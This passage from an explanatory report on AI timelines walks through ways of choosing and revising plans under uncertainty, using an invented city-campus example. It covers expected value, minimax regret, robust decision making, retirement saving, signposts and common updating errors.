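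| Long stall | 30% | 10% | 10% | 39% |

The planners need several questions because an ordinary recession would also cut graduate jobs. They could add one on whether junior lawyers and programmers lose more work than builders, who usually suffer badly in a recession.

It is unclear how well this works over decades. The Forecasting Research Institute's best near-term questions did little to settle the disagreement about extinction from AI. Questions about the speed of AI progress should be more useful, because scenarios with fast and slow progress begin to differ within a year or two.

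CFG's Plateau and *AI 2027* came out within months of each other in 2025 and described 2026 differently. In Plateau, progress has flattened by late 2026 and talk of an AI arms race has mostly faded. In reality, AI solved a Millennium Prize problem that September. Asking forecasters in 2025 about AI's progress in mathematics could have given early evidence against a stall in 2026, although most of them would have underestimated that progress too.

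The dated version of Plateau has therefore failed, but progress could still stall later, in 2029 or 2033, with AI at a much higher level than CFG imagined. The city should keep a stall among its scenarios but start it from the AI of late 2026, which can already do much of what the campus would train students to do.

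## Choosing plans under uncertain AI timelines and revising them

The planners of the city's campus can now estimate how each plan would fare in each future, but they still have to choose a plan, and none is best in every future. Convergence Analysis expects the same difficulty with most AI strategies.

### Expected value and regret

Suppose the city has three plans. Under plan A, it prepares only for early transformative AI, so it cancels the campus and spends the money on a nursing school and retraining. Under plan B, it ignores AI and builds all 8,000 places at once. Under plan C, it first builds half the places, in buildings that could become hospital wards or flats, and decides about the rest in 2032. The planners score each result from 0 to 100, and all the numbers in this example are invented.

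| Plan | Early arrival | Middle | Late | Expected value (weights 25, 35, 40%) | Expected value (weights 10, 30, 60%) | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: prepare only for early arrival | 90 | 50 | 20 | 48 | 36 | 70 |
| B: ignore it | 10 | 50 | 90 | 56 | 70 | 80 |
| C: act in stages | 55 | 50 | 65 | 57 | 59.5 | 35 |

The expected value of a plan is the average of its scores, weighted by the probability of each future. For plan C and the first set of weights, it is 0.25 × 55 + 0.35 × 50 + 0.40 × 65, or about 57.

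Regret is the gap between a plan's score and the score of the best plan for the future that happened. If AI arrives early, plan B scores 10 when plan A would have scored 90, so plan B's regret is 80. A planner who wants to minimise the maximum regret finds each plan's largest regret and picks the plan with the smallest one. That is plan C whatever probabilities the planner gives the futures, because the calculation doesn't use them.

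With the first weights, plan C also has the highest expected value, but only by about one point. That lead depends on plan B's score of 10 if AI arrives early, which is a guess. Early AI might leave people too poor to study, or give them enough money and free time to fill the campus for pleasure. Plan B would have the highest expected value if its average score across such cases were above 15. Convergence Analysis recommends considering the arrival date together with other uncertainties because a combination can reverse a preference that seemed obvious.

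### When the two rules disagree

With the second weights, plan B beats plan C by 10.5 points on expected value, but plan C still has the smallest maximum regret. A city that chooses plan C gives up that difference on average to cut its largest possible regret from 80 to 35.

Fear of bankruptcy is a weak reason to accept that trade-off if the planners already took bankruptcy into account when they gave plan B a score of 10, because they would be counting it twice. Doubt about the probabilities is a better reason, but it has to be fairly strong, since a planner who averaged the two sets of weights would still prefer plan B, by 63 to 58.

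A national government can't rely on averages even if it funds fifty campuses, because early AI would affect all of them at once. An insurer can, because houses mostly burn down one at a time.

The rule of minimising the maximum regret has serious faults. It would favour plan C even if the chance of early arrival were one in a million. The choice can also depend on plans that nobody adopts. Suppose someone proposes plan D, a much larger campus that scores 0, 50 and 150. Plan C's largest regret rises to 85, because it does far worse than plan D if AI arrives late. Plan B's stays at 80, so the rule now favours plan B, although plans B and C have not changed. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) lists further faults that the statistician L. J. Savage described. When a group uses the rule, for example, an opinion counts equally whether one person holds it or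 a hundred do, and members can manipulate the result by lying about their beliefs.

### Robust decision making

Lempert and colleagues developed a more flexible method for what they call deep uncertainty, in which people don't know or can't agree on how the world works, how likely different futures are, or what counts as a good outcome. Robust decision making means looking for a plan that does reasonably well, compared with the alternatives, across a wide range of futures and values. It has six steps:

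1. List the possible actions, the uncertainties nobody controls, the measures of success and the relationships between them.
2. Use a computer model to generate hundreds or even millions of futures, and test each plan in them.
3. Pick a plan that seems to have small regret nearly everywhere.
4. Search for futures in which that plan fails badly.
5. Improve the plan, ask people for surprises that might defeat it, and test it again.
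6. Work out how likely the remaining failures would have to be before another plan became the better choice.

Lempert and colleagues tried the method on pollution and economic growth in the twenty-first century. An early candidate, a strict pollution target for rich and poor countries, looked good until a computer search found futures in which cutting pollution in poor countries cost about ten times as much as in the past, and the target wrecked those countries' economies. The researchers added a safety valve that relaxed the target whenever its cost exceeded 1% of GDP. The new plan had high regret in only 51 of 2,278 futures.

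In the last step, they calculated that a government should keep the safety valve unless it thought each of those 51 futures was nearly ten times as likely as each of the others, which would give the 51 a combined probability of about 19%. People who disagree about the exact risk can still agree on the plan if they all think the risk is below 19%.

The plan failed in 51 of the futures tested, or about 2%, but that isn't its probability of failing. The share depends on which futures the computer generated and which ones someone judged plausible enough to include. A model built on the economy of the past could generate a million futures and never produce one where machines do most of the work. The researchers tested a few surprises, and a sudden improvement in technology cut the tenfold figure to fivefold. Their model was also very simple, and they made no policy recommendations from it.

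The city can do the last step by hand. If the chance of middle arrival stays at 35%, plan C has the highest expected value when the chance of early arrival is between about 23% and 37%. Plan B is best below that range and plan A above it. The planners therefore don't need to settle whether the chance of early arrival is 26% or 34%.

Robust plans suit organisations with a lot to lose. Lempert and colleagues acknowledge that an entrepreneur who will risk nearly everything for a huge gain may care more about the few futures where that gain is possible. Governments are usually more cautious. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) argues that the US should aim to avoid strategic disaster whatever course AI takes and keep its long-term options open, instead of focusing on winning the race to advanced AI or trying to slow it.

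### Saving for retirement

*Musk Is Wrong About AI and Retirement* (Schrager, 2026) disputes Elon Musk's prediction that AI will make people so rich within ten or twenty years that saving for retirement becomes pointless. In one scenario from the Advisor Perspectives (2026) version of the column, AI proves useful but raises productivity slowly. Data centres then lose money, the stock market takes years to recover, and governments have less tax revenue to pay for what they have promised, so people would need savings. Savings would be useless if AI killed everyone, but Schrager thinks that possibility shouldn't decide anyone's retirement plan.

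*How much money should we be saving for retirement?* (2025) proposes scaling your retirement savings by the probability that transformative AI will not have arrived by the time you retire. If that probability is 60%, someone who would normally save 20% of their income would save 12%.

This is close to the right answer if savings become worthless when transformative AI arrives and each doubling of a person's spending adds the same amount to their well-being. A standard economic model with these assumptions gives 13%. But many people fear poverty in old age more than these assumptions imply. If their risk aversion, on the scale economists use, is three instead of one, the answer rises to about 17%.

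Savings might also become more valuable. If AI takes most jobs but people keep their shares, those with savings could live on them while everyone else depends on the state. So the 60% rule probably gives too low a figure for most people. As a commenter in *rational retirement plans* argues, short timelines might justify saving less, but probably not saving nothing.

### Education, research and buildings

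*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends timing each kind of policy by the evidence most relevant to it. Under this approach, governments would tie security measures to what AI can do, fund innovation continuously whatever the AI timeline, and adjust workforce policy as they see effects on jobs and productivity. The workforce advice suits a six-month retraining course, which a government can start after jobs begin to disappear. It is less useful for training doctors, because a student who starts in 2027 may not finish until the late 2030s.

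Projects that take years to pay off lose some of their expected value if AI might arrive first, but often less than people assume. Ord (2026), in *Broad Timelines*, estimates that a book takes about five years to have a real impact, including writing and publication. Ord gives transformative AI a 20% chance of arriving within five years, so a new book keeps about 80% of its expected value. If the chance were 60%, the book would keep 40%, and might still be worth more than the author's next-best project. The same reasoning applies to a PhD or a new research field.

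A lender who needs the campus to stay full until 2060 is taking a much bigger risk than an author who needs five years. If the yearly chance of arrival stayed constant at the rate implied by Ord's one in five, the chance of reaching 2060 without transformative AI would be 23%. Ord expects the yearly chance to fall eventually, which would make that figure somewhat higher.

### What to do now and what to delay

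A planner can act on fairly weak evidence when the step is easy to undo. For example, the city could rent lecture rooms for three years or run a trial course in elderly care. It needs much better evidence before borrowing money that would take decades of student fees to repay.

Options fall between these. They cost money now and keep a later choice open. Suppose convertible floors would add $4 million to the cost of the campus and save $20 million if the city later had to turn lecture halls into hospital wards. The city should pay for the floors if the chance of needing the wards is above 20%. It might also buy the land for the second stage, or pay a builder for the right to cancel.

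Some commitments fail if AI arrives early. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) gives the example of supporting junior politicians, who need years to reach more powerful posts. Others fail if it arrives late, such as spending one's pension at 45 or investing all of it in today's leading AI companies, which rivals may have overtaken by 2040.

Delay can also be a commitment. Ord argues that the uncertainty about timelines will probably last until transformative AI arrives, when only crude responses will be possible. Lempert and colleagues warn that officials sometimes call a plan "adaptive" to avoid a hard choice or pass it to someone else. Plan C is a real plan only if the city has already decided what it will look at in 2032 and who will make the decision.

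### Should planners favour early arrival?

Some people who work on AI safety argue for concentrating on early arrival, even if late arrival is more likely. In a reply to Ord, Greenblatt writes that few people are working on the problem now, so each can achieve more, and that AI is more dangerous if it arrives early. Early arrival is also easier to plan for because the world would still resemble today's. Greenblatt adds that work aimed at early arrival usually remains useful if AI comes late, while work aimed at late arrival is less often useful if AI comes early.

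The value of preparing for a future depends on how likely that future is and how much the preparation would change if it happened. In the first set of weights, late arrival is 1.6 times as likely as early arrival. To be the better choice, work aimed at early arrival must therefore achieve more than 1.6 times as much if AI arrives early as work aimed at late arrival would achieve if AI arrives late.

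Forethought doubts that action always achieves more if AI arrives early. If AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, there will be little time to hire people, train them or start large projects, so a donor with billions of dollars may struggle to spend the money well. A donor who has until 2035 can also let the money grow. At 10% a year it would roughly double in eight years, and at 25% it would grow sixfold. Forethought says the resources of the effective altruism movement have grown at these rates, but they may not last.

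Preventing an AI takeover is also worth more if the future that follows is better. Forethought's two estimators judged that this future would be 29% and 54% better if automation comes in 2035 instead of 2027, mainly because they thought a very fast transition was more likely to leave a few people in control. Leaving aside how likely each date is, focusing on 2027 therefore makes sense only if the same person could reduce takeover risk about 1.3 to 1.5 times as much in that case as in the 2035 one. These figures are very uncertain. The estimators' scores for the 2027 future differed almost fivefold (0.21 and 0.044), and they admit they might have ranked 2027 above 2035 on another day.

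Forethought concludes that experienced researchers who can start immediately should probably focus on early arrival, and that donors should probably focus on dates nearer 2035. It tentatively suggests that people trying to improve society after the transition should focus on 2045. This division seems sensible even if the numbers behind it are unreliable, because it follows from how long each kind of work takes.

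Urgency is a good argument for doing early-arrival work first if the other work can wait. Suppose a team can do one project at a time. One project is worth 10 points if AI arrives early (a 25% chance), but only if the team does it now. The other is worth 10 points if AI arrives late (a 40% chance), or 8 points in that case if the team starts it five years from now. Doing the early project first gives an expected 2.5 + 3.2, or 5.7 points, compared with 4 for doing the late project first. But if the delay would cut the late project's value from 10 points to 2, doing the early project first would give only 3.3 points, so the late project should go first. Founding a research field often loses much of its value when delayed, since money can't easily replace the lost years.

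Ord thinks governments, universities and civil society do too little to prepare for early arrival, while people already working on AI safety may neglect projects that need five years or more. So a city that has never considered transformative AI should probably give early arrival more attention, even if an AI safety charity should give it less.

### Choosing signposts in advance

A signpost is an observable event, named in advance, that would change how likely different scenarios seem and trigger a change of plan. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* suggests two that would cast doubt on longer timelines: AI completing multi-week software projects by itself, and AI automating more than half of AI research. The second is hard for outsiders to observe, so the report recommends that the leading companies measure it in a standard way.

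The planners should write down how likely each signpost is if AI arrives early and how likely it is otherwise. They can then work out how far it should move them:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the signpost if AI arrives early ÷ chance of the signpost otherwise)

A 25% chance of early arrival means odds of 1 to 3. If planners observe a signpost that is three times as likely when AI arrives early as when it doesn't, the odds become 3 to 3, or a 50% chance. The next table applies the formula to three signposts, with invented probabilities and a starting chance of 25% for each.

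| Signpost | Chance if AI arrives early | Chance otherwise | Chance of early arrival if it happens | Chance of early arrival if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 2028, adverts for graduate jobs fall by 20% while those for builders hold steady | 60% | 20% | 50% | 14% |
| By the end of 2027, AI completes multi-week software projects by itself | 90% | 60% | 33% | 8% |
| During 2027, an AI system sets a new record on a well-known test | 95% | 80% | 28% | 8% |

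A new record should hardly change anyone's mind, even though it would make headlines, because one would probably be set anyway. A year without a new record would be much stronger evidence.

The signpost about jobs could change the city's decision. This calculation starts from the first weights and assumes the signpost is equally likely under middle and late arrival. If it happens, plan A has the highest expected value, at 62. If it doesn't, plan B does, at about 63. Waiting to find out before choosing would therefore give an average of about 62, compared with 57 for choosing plan C now. Waiting is worthwhile if higher building costs and lost student places reduce that average by less than about five points.

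A signpost also has to appear early enough for planners to act on it. If the city needs two years to redesign a building, a sign that comes six months before transformative AI is too late. Planners can also rehearse their response. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises in which participants advise the US government during a crisis that is itself a signpost on the way to transformative AI.

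How often a plan is reviewed should depend on how fast events move and how hard the plan is to change. Kokotajlo and colleagues planned to update their timelines every quarter, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that annual reviews will be too slow if transformative AI could come in the late 2020s. The city could check its signposts every three months but reconsider the building contract once a year, unless a signpost named in advance triggers an earlier review.

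### Common mistakes in revising a plan

People often overreact to one striking result. To raise the probability of early transformative AI from 25% to 90% on a single piece of evidence, a planner would have to think that evidence 27 times as likely if AI arrives early as if it doesn't, and few events are that informative. AI's run of mathematical proofs in the autumn of 2026, for example, was much weaker evidence about when AI would replace a city's accountants than about its ability in mathematics.

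Counting the same evidence twice has a similar effect. Suppose two reports each seem three times as likely if AI will arrive early as if it won't. Treating them as independent raises the chance of early arrival from 25% to 75%, but if the second report only repeats the first one's data, the chance should rise only to 50%. A simple check on both mistakes is that someone who now gives early arrival a 25% chance can't consistently think they will more likely than not be at 50% or higher next year, because the average chance they expect to give next year would then be above 25%.

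A planner can also revise the plan too often. Early in 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder moved by more than a year in a single quarter. A city that cancelled or restarted its campus after every such update would waste a lot of money. It could instead switch from plan C to plan A only when the estimated chance of early arrival has been above 45% for two reviews in a row, and switch back only when it falls below 30%. The gap between these thresholds should be wider if switching is expensive.

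Moving the milestone makes it impossible to tell whether a forecast was right. Ord compares the arrival of AGI to walking up a mountain into a cloud, where the mist thickens gradually and no step is clearly the first one inside. People can easily decide that AGI has or hasn't arrived based on whether they expected it soon. The city should choose a specific test now and keep to it, even if the test later seems a little arbitrary.

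Forecasters can still change their minds about what it takes to reach a milestone. In the same update, Kokotajlo estimated that an AI would need to handle software tasks that take one year of work, rather than three, to count as an automated coder, because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had performed impressively. The definition of an automated coder stayed the same, and the group published the change and the reason, so readers could see how much of the new date came from Kokotajlo's judgement and how much from new measurements. If a definition itself has to change, the forecaster should keep the old forecast and score it by the old definition.
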